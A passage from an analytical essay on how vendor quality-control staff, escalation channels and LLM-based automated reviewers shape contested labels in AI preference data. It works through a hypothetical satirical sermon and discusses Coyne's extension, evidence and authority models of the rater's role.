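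That choice can determine whether an answer becomes a rule. If the representative sends the answer on the sermon to all 40 raters, it changes the guidelines in practice. A reply to only the rater who asked settles a few items at most.

The researchers received no comments on the training materials from the vendor's raters, so they revised the vendor's guidelines and videos based on what the in-house group found confusing. This was sensible, because the vendor's raters had been making the same mistakes. But those mistakes were about things like attaching a wide enough range of documents. With the sermon, the in-house group might have had different doubts from the vendor's raters, who would then have received rules that didn't address their own.

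Some instructions evidently didn't get through to the vendor's raters. In a survey near the end of the project, all seven in-house raters described the steps of the task in the intended order. Of the ten vendor raters who answered the survey and had each written more than 100 conversations, three still had the order wrong. Working through a vendor may not be the reason, since the two groups also differed in pay, age and experience.

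Fieldwork in China helps to explain why vendors want so many doubts resolved. *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, draws on nine months at several sites and traces the difficulties of AI trainers' daily work to clients' demands for high accuracy. A related paper, *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (2025), introduces the term "precision labor" for the hidden work of removing ambiguity and uncertainty. *Good for tech*, a study of disabled data workers in China, found that smart-home projects favoured a stable team because its members had to keep agreeing on how to interpret ambiguous data and elusive rules. Such rules are hard for newcomers to learn, and a rater who joins the sermon project in the fourth week may not know that a ruling exists.

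### Obeying the client and guessing its wishes

There is a good case that quality-control staff pass on the client's answers to hard cases, or predict them when they have none, rather than deciding the cases themselves. A client who dislikes the result can reject the data. Managers and workers whom Miceli and colleagues interviewed defined quality as doing what the client expects. Eva said that when in doubt the company asks clients and "usually" obeys "everything that they say". If this is right, an analyst with the opposite view of religious satire but the same understanding of the client would give the sermon the same label.

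The arrangement in *Safe RLHF* comes close to this ideal. The vendor's quality-control team could take raters' doubts to its client, the researchers, as often as daily. The researchers had considered large international platforms but chose a local firm because they wanted closer oversight, including meetings in person. Because the client was so easy to reach, the team rarely needed to invent an answer. The team still had some influence, since it saw all the work while the researchers might see only a tenth.

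One result from the same project suggests that a client's view of a trade-off is hard to pass on to raters. To compare with separate rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers also had raters give a single overall preference under an otherwise unchanged labelling procedure. Agreement between raters was 61.65% on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The researchers inspected a tenth of the work and approved, on average, less than 80% of the overall preferences, compared with at least 90% under the separate system.

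The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a batch had to reach 90% to be accepted. Still, when raters had to weigh the two goals against each other, at least a fifth of their labels did not match the researchers' judgment, despite a procedure designed to keep raters and researchers aligned. This was the client's own experiment, and under an ordinary contract such work would probably have failed the quality check. If 80% of labels match the client's view, a batch passes a 90% threshold less than 1% of the time when the client checks 100 items, and about 21% of the time when the client checks only 20.

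An analyst can also only predict the client's view if the client has one. Its researchers may never have thought about satirical sermons, or they may disagree. The analyst's answer then becomes the policy by default, and the client may adopt it when it sees the data. An analyst who enjoys religious satire may also find it easier to believe that the client would allow it. Interviews can't rule this out, because staff who think they are guessing the client's wishes could still be guided by their own.

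A shared rule also means that one wrong guess can affect every label. If raters guess the client's answer separately and each is right 80% of the time, about a fifth of the sermon labels will differ from the client's answer. If one analyst with the same accuracy rules for everyone, and everyone follows the ruling, there is an 80% chance that all the labels match the client's answer and a 20% chance that none do.

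The client can't correct a ruling it never hears about. At a hypothetical vendor where team leaders answer four out of five questions and analysts answer four out of five of the rest, only one question in 25 reaches the client. Miceli and Posada (2021) report in *Wisdom for the Crowd* that at a real vendor in Argentina, workers' concerns passed through layers of management and hardly ever reached the client.

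### What a 97% acceptance rate can mean

If the client's control rests on its power to reject data, how often clients reject data matters. In June 2026, Scale AI reported that the AI labs it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. The company did not define acceptance or explain how the labs check the data.

A 97% acceptance rate could result from close adherence to the client's wishes or from light checking by the client. If m is the share of items that match the client's wishes, and c is the share of mismatches that the client catches and rejects, the acceptance rate is 1 − (1 − m)c, so several combinations of m and c give 97%.

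| Mismatches the client catches | Data that match the client's wishes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 25% | 88% |
| 10% | 70% |

The calculation changes if labs accept or reject whole batches. Under the rule from *Safe RLHF*, with 100 items checked per batch, a vendor whose labels match the client's view 94% of the time would pass about 96% of its batches. This would hold even if every mismatch were a contested item that the vendor had decided against the client's wishes.

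An overall acceptance rate shows little about rare items. Disputes like the one over the sermon made up only about 1% to 2% of the pairs that *Diverging Preferences* examined. If such disputes made up 2% of a delivery, the vendor could contradict the client on every one of them, and the client could reject them all and still accept 98% of the delivery. To learn who decides these cases, an outsider would need the acceptance rate for those cases alone.

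The acceptance rate also depends on how much work the vendor discards before delivery. At IBM, the vendor's quality team rejected 309 of 800 conversations and delivered the other 491. In-house raters then reviewed a sample of those on IBM's behalf and accepted 69% of it. If the rest of the 491 would have been accepted at the same rate, and IBM would have rejected all 309 that the vendor discarded, the acceptance rate for all 800 would have been about 42%.

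Those figures also show that vendor staff failed to predict what a client would accept. Their team had approved every conversation in the sample, but the in-house reviewers rejected 31%. The same reviewers accepted 87% of the conversations written in-house, though they belonged to a group of seven and may have favoured their own group's style. Accepted conversations also included some that the reviewers had edited first.

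A client that seldom checks deliveries may still strongly influence its vendor. If a vendor could lose a large contract over one bad delivery, its staff have good reason to be careful, even if they expect the client to read only a few items. *Making Data Work Count*, by Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, reports that people at two outsourcing centres in India presumed they could manage everything, including quality, by counting. A vendor that manages quality this way would naturally treat the acceptance rate as a target.

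But aiming for acceptance can lead staff to rule against what they think the client wants. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the client wants the model to write the sermon. The analyst also expects the client to reject an unwanted sermon half the time, because it looks alarming, but an unwanted refusal only a tenth of the time. Ruling for "comply" then carries a 20% risk of rejection (0.4 × 0.5), and ruling for "decline" a 6% risk (0.6 × 0.1). "Decline" is the safer ruling, even though the analyst thinks the client would probably prefer "comply". The label in this case depends on which mistakes the client tends to notice, rather than on the analyst's values or the client's.

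### Values already in the instructions

A different objection is that the client has settled many value questions before any vendor staff see the data. Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents from three labelling platforms used in Venezuela and one company in Argentina, and interviewed 27 raters and computer-vision practitioners. They found that the instructions contained the clients' assumptions about the world. Most instructions for labelling people by race followed US conventions, and instructions for self-driving cars listed North American road signs and animals that made little sense to Latin American workers. Some documents included threats of bans or loss of pay for poor work. In this account, quality-control staff mainly enforce the clients' decisions.

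*The data-production dispositif*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of later research, gives the example of instructions to label faces as "female" or "male". Raters who follow them have to guess each person's gender and can't give any other answer. In Sofia, Miceli and colleagues observed a project with similar instructions. The client's short email specified two sexes, several age bands and seven ethnic labels, including "Caucasian", "Japanese" and "Afroamerican". Ali found the task easy and couldn't recall anyone asking a question about it. Nobody saw anything to escalate, so escalation had no effect on those categories.

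This objection is strong where the instructions cover the case. An analyst can't rule in favour of a label that the form doesn't offer. The instructions can also favour one answer to a question they leave open. If the guidelines for the sermon mention the offence to believers but not the value of mocking powerful people, an analyst has more written support for declining. But the guidelines still don't rank the two rules, so someone has to decide which takes priority.

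Miceli and Posada presented their findings as preliminary, and 152 of the 210 documents concerned self-driving cars. Instructions for chatbot data, which are often intricate, may settle more cases or create more conflicts between rules.

### The raters' own positions

When the instructions don't cover a case and no one asks about it, the rater decides. In *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collected and labelled images involving identity, such as demographic categories and clothing. They found that workers' social positions influenced their decisions, and that social biases could enter the data when clients' instructions did not address that influence. They also argue that workers are not the only people whose positions shape the data.

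Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) take up the same issue for language models in *Label from Somewhere*. They invited 30 crowd workers to reflect on how their social position shaped their judgments. They argue that whether a text seems fair depends on the reader as well as on what the text says. The method helps bring out reasons that a bare label hides. However, people asked to look for the influence of their background may be more likely to find it, and the interviews were not designed to measure how many labels their background changes.

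A ruling on the sermon reduces this influence, because raters who accept it stop using their own judgment. But raters still affect which cases lead to a ruling. Suppose the 40% who would decline find the sermon troubling and each has a 10% chance of asking about it, while the 60% who would comply are less troubled and each has a 2% chance. About 77% of the questions will then come from raters who would decline. They are likely to ask whether a model may mock a religious leader, and an analyst who receives that question will probably look up the rule on offence. The other raters would ask whether the model may refuse a lawful joke, and the analyst would then probably look up the rule on refusals.

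## Automated reviewers built from expert answers

An analyst's ruling on the satirical sermon, if posted in a chat channel, reaches only the raters who read and remember it. If the vendor puts the ruling in the instructions of a language model that checks every label, it applies to the whole project, including the work of raters who join later. In *LLM QA*, the vendor Toloka argues for such automated reviewers on the grounds that human reviewers can't keep up with the amount of data that leading AI developers need. The model needs a standard to check labels against, which its builders usually take from experts' answers to a small set of items.

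### From expert answers to verdicts

To build an automated reviewer, staff write the rules, collect a gold set of items with experts' answers, adjust the model until its verdicts match those answers, and then run it on all incoming work. Vendors also use gold items to test human raters and remove those who fail, but when the model gives a wrong answer, staff correct it.

A rubric's wording can have unintended effects. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), two open models scored news summaries on four criteria. On three of them, alpha between each model and a panel of experts was between 0.48 and 0.64. On fluency it was negative for both models, at −0.42 and −0.11. The rubric counted formatting problems as a flaw, and every summary was in lower case, which the researchers think may have contributed to the disagreement.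 This is probably not the whole explanation, because crowd workers had also disagreed systematically with the experts on fluency. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from the models' internal activity, alpha on fluency rose to 0.56 for one model and 0.60 for the other.

Someone has to choose whose answers an automated reviewer should match. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, compared its researchers' labels on 30 test items with the majority view of crowd workers. Agreement (kappa) was 0.62 on whether a response leaked something and only 0.39 on omissions. A reviewer tuned to match the researchers would therefore give different verdicts from one tuned to match the crowd.

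Gold sets can also be tiny. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), the developers tuned their reviewer on 20 labelled examples and tested it on 10. On those 10, its alignment with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. A set that small would probably contain nothing like the sermon. The human answers aren't always independent of the model either. The review tool in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) shows people a model's suggested label before they enter their own, although it makes them choose from the full list of labels so that they can't just approve the suggestion.

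To adjust the reviewer, staff can retrain the model on human judgments, rewrite its prompt, or use a small labelled sample to convert its scores to a human scale. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) notes that retraining has to be repeated whenever the rubric, the subject or the underlying model changes. Staff also have to decide what counts as a match between the reviewer and the expert. The method in *TAG* (2026) is meant to preserve an expert's pattern of accepting and rejecting work, rather than just raise the share of correct verdicts, so a reviewer modelled on a strict expert should also be strict.

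The last choice is what to do with a label that the model disagrees with. For *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car features mentioned in adverts, researchers had a model relabel 5,440 records and scored 44 annotator accounts against it. They had planned to flag only accounts that did badly against both the model and other people, but none did. They then removed the two accounts that had clearly done badly against the model alone, and replaced the labels on their 30 records with the model's. The researchers read every affected record and found that the annotators had misread the task, so the removals were probably justified. Agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693, but replacing people's labels with the model's will always raise it. If a vendor did this with the sermon and a model that favoured complying, the vendor would remove the raters who would decline and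 then record higher agreement.

### Scale AI's Archie and autoraters

Scale AI calls its automated review system Archie, short for Automated Review & Checking with Human-In-the-loop Evaluation. According to the company's June 2026 description, one feature turns a project's specifications into checks that models can run, which can cut setup from days to minutes. Another, called auto-hillclimbing, repeatedly rewrites the models' prompts and tests each version against a calibration set of ideal examples. Models then check each task, while human experts handle edge cases and set the standards. Archie has to perform as well as expert human reviewers before Scale AI uses it on a project. The company can also configure each part to a customer's standards.

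The description gives no results for contested questions, and it doesn't explain who chooses the ideal examples or how the system recognises an edge case. In the sermon case, if an ideal example shows a model declining to mock a bishop, a tuned reviewer may confidently reject "comply" labels, and no expert will see the item because the system didn't recognise it as an edge case.

Scale has published more detail about an earlier set of "autoraters" for difficult problems in subjects such as mathematics and science. Two language models first solve a problem separately. If they disagree with each other or with the submitted answer, they debate it, and a third model gives the verdict. On the company's hardest dataset, this caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. The debates also increased the rate at which the system rejected correct answers, by an average of 29 percentage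 points across the tests. Scale considered this a worthwhile tradeoff for catching more mistakes.

Scale also used the debates to give raters live feedback. Only 15% of raters on the trial project engaged with it, but 87% of those changed a wrong answer to the right one. These results are useful for problems with a right answer, which the models can look for independently before they debate. On the sermon, the two debaters could produce good arguments for both sides, but the third model would still have to choose one, and Scale's figures don't show whose preference that choice would reflect.

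### How RE-AD splits guidelines into checks

*RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Uber's data business, Uber AI Solutions, describes a system that checks a rater's work while the rater is still writing. A language model first breaks the project's guidelines into rules, checking that each contains only one requirement and that none overlap. Ordinary code then checks formatting rules, such as a word limit. A small model checks simple rules, such as whether the first message includes a greeting, and a stronger model checks subjective ones, such as whether the tone is professional. The rater typically gets the results in about 2.3 seconds.

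To test RE-AD, the researchers had language models write a guideline with 20 rules and conversations that followed all of them, then insert one violation into each conversation. RE-AD's overall F1 score was 0.749. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of violations it flags.

| Type of rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
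| Simple | 91% | 82% | 0.86 |
| Subjective | 40% | 88% | 0.55 |

Six in ten flags on subjective rules were false alarms. A separate language model supplied the answer key for these rules, so even that figure depends on that model's accuracy. Malreddy and colleagues attribute many of the errors to requirements that people could reasonably interpret in different ways.

Checking all the rules together with the stronger model raised F1 on subjective rules to 0.61, although it took about 37 seconds. The researchers suggest that splitting up the guidelines removes context that some judgments need. In the sermon case, for example, one check would find that the sermon breaks the rule against gratuitous offence, and another that the refusal breaks the rule against refusing lawful creative requests. Both findings could be correct, but neither check weighs one rule against the other. Human raters have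 a similar difficulty. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of raters agreed on 92% of comparisons of a single attribute but on only 62% of overall winners, in a small set made up mostly of disputed cases.

Over a month of use on a large labelling project, raters accepted and fixed 82% of the errors that RE-AD flagged. This figure does not measure accuracy, because it leaves out the errors the system missed and counts every accepted flag as correct. Some raters may have been persuaded, while others may have found it quicker to make the change than to think about it. The figure also combines all three types of rule, and Malreddy and colleagues acknowledge that interface changes and raters' growing experience probably affected it.

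Because the subjective checks were so often wrong, the researchers made RE-AD's flags advisory, so a rater can dismiss one and submit the work anyway. This protects raters who are sure of their answers, but the flags can still change the data. Suppose the system flags every "comply" label on the sermon as offensive, and raters who accept the flag switch to "decline". If raters accept 82% of these flags, "comply" labels fall from 60% to 11%. Even if they accept only a quarter, the share falls to 45%. Staff can also learn from the record of dismissals. If raters dismiss most flags under one rule and few under the others, staff have reason to suspect that people disagree about that rule.

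### Forum AI's expert panels

Forum AI builds automated reviewers to evaluate finished AI systems rather than to check raters' labels, but it uses the same steps and documents what it does when experts disagree. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes its method. The company interviews senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, about how they judge particular AI answers. A small group of internal experts turns the interviews into written standards. Other experts, most of whom did not help develop the standards, apply them to a set of answers to create the gold set.

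When two of these experts disagree on an item, a senior expert picks the final label. Forum AI takes a recurring disagreement as a sign that the standard is ambiguous and revises it. Disputes it considers "reasonable pluralism", in which careful experts hold different views, go to a larger group, which decides by majority vote if it can't agree. Forum AI then freezes the standards and adjusts only the model, so that engineers can't redefine the labels to suit it.

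This procedure distinguishes value disputes from mistakes, but it still ends with one label. The standards also settle some disputes before anyone votes. Forum AI's rules on political neutrality count a model as neutral when it argues a position at the user's request, but not when it refuses to. A similar rule for the sermon would favour complying, whatever the experts who labelled the gold set thought. Goldfarb and colleagues don't claim that their definition of neutrality is the only one or the best.

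On a held-out test of about 160 items, two experts judged whether answers were neutral and agreed with an alpha of 0.72. The automated reviewer reached an F1 of 0.86 against the final labels, which included the senior expert's decisions on disputed items. With only two possible verdicts, that alpha means the experts disagreed on at most about 14% of the items, or 22 of them. The automated reviewer also differed from the final label on about 22 items, but the published results don't show how far these two groups of items overlap. F1 would be about the same whether the reviewer matched every undisputed label and missed every disputed one, or reproduced the senior expert's choice in every dispute and made its mistakes elsewhere.

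A higher score wouldn't show that the experts disagreed either. If a panel votes 60 to 40 for complying with the sermon request and the gold label is "comply", a reviewer that always answers "comply" gets the same perfect score as it would if the panel had been unanimous. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that single labels can erase meaningful ambiguity and that another panel of equally qualified experts might produce different labels. They plan to record ambiguity explicitly in future.

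Relying on single labels can also lead a company to choose the wrong model. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) considered cases where people find more than one answer reasonable but have to select one. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The model they chose using the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for several reasonable answers.

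### Ten answers and 50,000 labels

Suppose a vendor has a million labels to check, 50,000 of which concern contested value questions. It tunes its automated reviewer on 200 gold items, ten of them contested. If the reviewer's verdicts on contested labels follow those ten answers, each answer influences the verdicts on 5,000 labels on average.

Human reviewers would spread this influence across more people. The vendor might have 100 people review 500 contested labels each. If 60 of them favoured complying with requests like the sermon, and all 100 changed every label they disagreed with, about 60% of the final labels on such requests would be "comply". A single automated reviewer tuned on the answer "comply" could give that label to nearly all such requests.

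The ten answers may have much less influence than this, however. A prompt that gets all ten wrong can still score 95% by matching the other 190. If staff stop tuning at 95%, the contested answers need not have affected the reviewer at all, and the verdict on the sermon would then depend on the written rules and on whatever the model had learned in its original training. With a target of 97%, the prompt would have to match at least four of the ten. A requirement to match expert reviewers overall, like the one Scale AI sets for Archie, could also give contested answers little influence if most of the test items are easy.

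### Whose judgments a model reproduces

An early comparison suggested that a model can side with one group of raters more than another. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) asked trained internal raters and outside raters from the general public to compare 209 pairs of answers, and the two groups agreed on 70% of them. The team then tested GPT-4 separately on 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the groups had disagreed on them. GPT-4 agreed with the internal raters on 64% of these pairs and with the outside raters on 44%. Because of how the pairs were chosen, these rates don't measure GPT-4's overall agreement with either group, but they do indicate that an automated reviewer based on GPT-4 would have overruled the outside raters more often than the internal ones.

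*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found the opposite in dietetics and mental health. The model agreed with lay users 80% of the time and with subject experts less often. When told to judge as an expert, it agreed more with the experts, and its agreement with lay users fell to 76%, so one line in a prompt can change how closely an automated reviewer matches each group.

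Newer models come closer to careful human coders, at least when they apply written definitions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and themselves as coders. On the seven tasks where the three coders agreed most, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and every model but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the coders' alpha was 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the coders much less than the models did.

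The models also tended to disagree with one another about the texts that divided the coders. Their disagreement on those texts was roughly three times as high as on the rest, and about as high as it would be if two of the 13 models dissented. A vendor could therefore run several models on each item and send the items they disagree on to human experts. But if all the models favour declining the sermon, the vendor would treat it as an easy case.

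He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, got less favourable results on software tasks, including ratings of how well a programmer's note explains a change to the code. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas of 0.60 to 0.64 with the median human rating. Alpha was 0.78 when the researchers compared each human rater with the median of the others. Part of the difference between the two studies may be due to the human raters. Nakamura and colleagues' coders had no training on the tasks and did not discuss them, which probably lowered their agreement and made the models look better by comparison.

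He and colleagues also explain that models can seem better than people on disputed items because the models are compared with the median rating, which is steadier than any one person's rating and so easier to agree with. On notes that divided the raters, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median, while the raters had only 0.40 with one another. When they compared each person with the median of the others on the same notes, alpha was 0.57, and the remaining gap could easily be chance. A vendor that used the first comparison to justify letting a model overrule raters on the sermon would be relying mostly on this statistical effect.

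Measuring a model's accuracy against a pooled label also reveals little about whose values it reproduces. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open models with groups of raters who had judged how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. When the models weren't told whose view to take, their answers were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Asking a model to judge as a member of a particular group tended to move its answers closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. A vendor therefore can't rely on such a prompt to restore the views that its automated reviewer leaves out.

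Replacing the language model behind a vendor's reviewer could also change the sermon's label, even if nobody has edited a rule or a gold answer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that different language models do not share a definition of safety.

Models have some biases that no one would defend as values. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, examined 1.25 million news comments labeled by crowd workers. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. A sermon speaks directly to its congregation, so a reviewer with this bias could reject the satirical sermon just because it often says "you". The bias did not appear in a set of chatbot dialogues,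 so it may not affect this kind of training data. But a vendor that measured only overall agreement with its gold set would be unlikely to notice it.

### Inspecting and reversing gold answers

A good reason to prefer automated reviewers, despite these problems, is that the judgments behind them are easier to check. Human reviewers and analysts make many rulings privately and, as Miceli and colleagues found, may leave no record. A fixed gold set puts the experts' answers in one place. A manager could not read 50,000 overrides, but could read all ten contested answers in an afternoon. If the gold set also keeps each expert's vote, the manager can see that four in ten experts would have declined the sermon and decide whether one label is enough.

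A vendor could also run the replacement test, which is hard to carry out on people. Its staff would reverse the ten contested answers, tune the reviewer again in the same way, and have it check the same 50,000 labels. They would also need to repeat the tuning with the original answers to see how many verdicts change by chance. If reversing the answers changed 40,000 more verdicts than that, the people who wrote the original answers had decided most of the contested questions. If it changed only 2,000 more, the written rules or the model's own tendencies had mattered more. Staff could test each of those by replacing it while keeping the gold answers fixed.

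## When overruling raters is justified and what is disclosed

Reversing an automated reviewer's gold answers can show whose view of the satirical sermon reached the training data, but not whether that person had the right to decide. When a reviewer at the vendor changes a rater's label from "comply" to "decline", the change may discard what the client was paying for, depending on why the client wanted the rater's judgment.

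### Three purposes of a rating

Coyne describes three roles raters can have. In the extension model, they should answer as the system's designers, meaning the client's researchers, would in cases the designers have no time to judge. The designers have no reason to keep an answer they think is wrong. In the evidence model, raters tell the designers something they don't already know, either a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's view, such as whether people find a word offensive. In the authority model, raters have a say because of who they are. They act as a "mini-legislature" for the public, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it mistaken.

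A single crowdworker has no authority to bind a company. Coyne argues that raters gain that authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to be bound by their answers. The company can still choose the questions and how to count the answers, much as a government sets up an independent agency and then stays out of its decisions.

Each role needs different checks. Coyne discusses gold answers and agreement measures directly, and most of the last column follows from the same reasoning.

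| What raters supply | Gold answers | Agreement measures | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgment | Make sense if they match the designers' views | Make sense | Make sense whenever the designers disagree |
| Evidence about facts | Make sense if they come from a reliable source | Make sense | Make sense if the reviewer knows more than the rater |
| Evidence about a community's views | Out of place | Out of place | Only for careless or fake answers |
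| Authority | Out of place | Out of place | Only for careless or fake answers |

Community views may be an exception. If the client asks raters to predict what most people think, and a good survey has already measured it, the survey result could serve as a gold answer. The test would measure how well raters know public opinion, regardless of their own views.

In the sermon example, 60% of raters favour complying. Under the extension model, that figure is only a clue to what the designers want, and if they want the AI to decline, "decline" is the right label for every rater. If the ratings are treated as evidence about a community, the 60% is the finding, and any override makes it less accurate. Under the authority model, a 60 to 40 vote by a representative panel would normally settle the matter in favour of complying, because majority rule usually decides such disputes.

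Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into parts and choosing a model for each. A lawyer could overrule a rater on whether the request is lawful, because that is a question of fact. To learn whether believers would find the jokes gratuitously offensive, the client would need to ask enough of them, because that is a question about a community. Reasonable people persistently disagree about whether the chatbot should write the sermon anyway, and no outside standard gives the answer. For such questions Coyne accepts extension or authority, but not evidence. A company has a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in its own speech, which favours extension. Calls for democratic control of AI favour authority, especially for politically controversial answers.

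After the question is split, someone still has to weigh offence against the value of satire. Coyne acknowledges this and replies that developers must choose one of the same three models for that judgment too.

Some models of the rater's role contradict each other. A company can't treat raters as the public's representatives while selecting them for agreement with its researchers, because the selection removes the independence that gave them authority. Treating raters' judgments as evidence is more compatible with treating raters as an authority. People obey juries partly because they tend to find the truth and partly because their members are drawn at random from the public. Treating raters as an extension of the designers usually conflicts with treating their judgments as evidence, except when the designers themselves want to follow the community's view.

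Instructions often don't make clear whether raters should judge as the designers would ("Which best fits company policy?") or provide evidence of other people's views ("Do you think that most people would find this offensive?"). Coyne quotes an OpenAI instruction to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose idea of harm to use. Suppose half the raters on the sermon answer for themselves, and 60% of them choose "comply". The other half guess what the company wants, and only 20% of them choose "comply". Only 40% of all the labels would then be "comply", although most raters would have written the sermon. A reviewer could easily mistake this disagreement for a difference in values.

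### OpenAI's and Anthropic's raters in 2022

Two projects from 2022 illustrate the contrast between extension and evidence, though neither shows how its company works today. One was OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

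The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. They chose people partly for how well they identified and responded to sensitive prompts, and partly for their agreement with the researchers. Coyne reports a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. A rater who matched the researchers on 95% of ordinary items and no contested ones would fall below 75% only if contested items made up more than 21% of the test. The cut-off alone therefore wouldn't exclude people who disagreed about a few cases like the sermon.

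Ouyang and colleagues attributed the result partly to the researchers, but also to the preferences of the raters, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and of OpenAI's customers, whose prompts made up much of the data. They didn't claim that any of these groups was the right source of values. They also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without a screening test. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened group did. So the screening seems to have made little difference to the overall verdict on everyday prompts, but an average over those prompts would hide a difference on rare disputes. Most comparisons in the training data also had only one rater.

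OpenAI also changed raters' priorities between stages. For training data, raters put helpfulness to the user first, because the researchers had left difficult decisions about refusals for later. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same careful rater could therefore prefer the sermon in training and the refusal in evaluation. A reviewer who enforced either priority would have been applying OpenAI's stated choice.

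The extension model works best if the designers agree among themselves. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, reports that researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, while raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on the same subset. Raters therefore matched a given researcher at least as often as another researcher did. Agreement among researchers was about 65% on the hardest comparisons and about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. One of those researchers might narrowly have missed the 75% mark in the later screening, although the tasks were different. A vendor that asks one person at the client about the sermon may be getting that person's view rather than the company's.

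*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the summary project tried to keep raters' judgments close to the researchers' through detailed instructions, an open channel for questions and regular feedback. Majority voting also helped, as the most common answer among three raters matched the researchers' 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single answers. Pooling answers therefore makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the designers' judgment of a summary, but it doesn't help a client who wants to know how opinion divides.

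In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic largely let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They assessed raters on how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations with the model were, and did not filter them by agreement. The raters' choices later proved to match the researchers' own only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

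Coyne classifies this as the evidence model, under which a low match with the researchers isn't a fault in itself. However, about 20 prolific workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk supplied roughly 80% of the data early in the project. If 60% of the public favoured the sermon, there would still be about a 13% chance that most people in a random sample of 20 would decline it. These 20 weren't a random sample either, since Anthropic invited only workers in the United States with a "master" qualification. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about the public's values, even though nobody overruled them.

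Anthropic's researchers did influence the data in smaller ways. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful", and they left out any comparison in which the rater chose the weakest available preference. Coyne adds that they kept a Slack channel to discuss hard cases, but Bai and colleagues say the channel was for making sure pay was fair and letting raters report problems. If the researchers also used it to tell raters how to judge difficult prompts, the raters' answers would have been less independent. Coyne accepts that such a channel may have been a practical necessity.

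### Misattribution

Coyne uses the term "misattribution" for public claims about raters that don't match what the company did with their answers. A company might present its training data as the judgment of the public or of experts after removing raters who disagreed with its researchers and changing the remaining labels. This misleads people about who is responsible. A company that really defers to experts or to a representative panel can say it had good reason not to interfere, but misattribution lets a company that kept control use the same excuse when its model causes harm. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term that Rubel, Castro and Pham introduced in 2019.

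Suppose a reviewer's overrides turned the raters' 60% in favour of the sermon into 45%. If the client then announced that most people didn't want chatbots to write such things, it would be reporting the opposite of what most raters said. OpenAI largely avoids this problem in its description of InstructGPT by stating that the model was trained partly to match the researchers' preferences.

Coyne's discussion of who may overrule raters is about designers. A vendor's reviewer usually didn't design the system, may have no special knowledge of religion or satire, and doesn't represent anyone, so their only authority is what the client has delegated. Under the extension model, the override is justified as a prediction of what the client would want. If a reviewer replaces every label they disagree with, the final labels match the client's view exactly as often as the reviewer's own judgments do.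 The overrides therefore improve the data only if the reviewer predicts the client's view better than the raters do. That is plausible for formatting rules, where the reviewer has seen many of the client's decisions. It is much less certain for the sermon if the client has never mentioned religious satire.

When a vendor supplies the data, preferences can also be misattributed without anyone lying. A client may buy what it believes are the preferences of a broad group of people and describe them that way in public. The vendor may have discarded split votes, removed raters with unusual opinions and let reviewers edit the rest, under a contract that specified only a level of quality. The vendor made no public claim, and the client didn't know its claim was wrong. To avoid this, the client has to say in advance which model it is using, and the vendor has to report any check that doesn't fit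 that model.

### The case for delegated discretion

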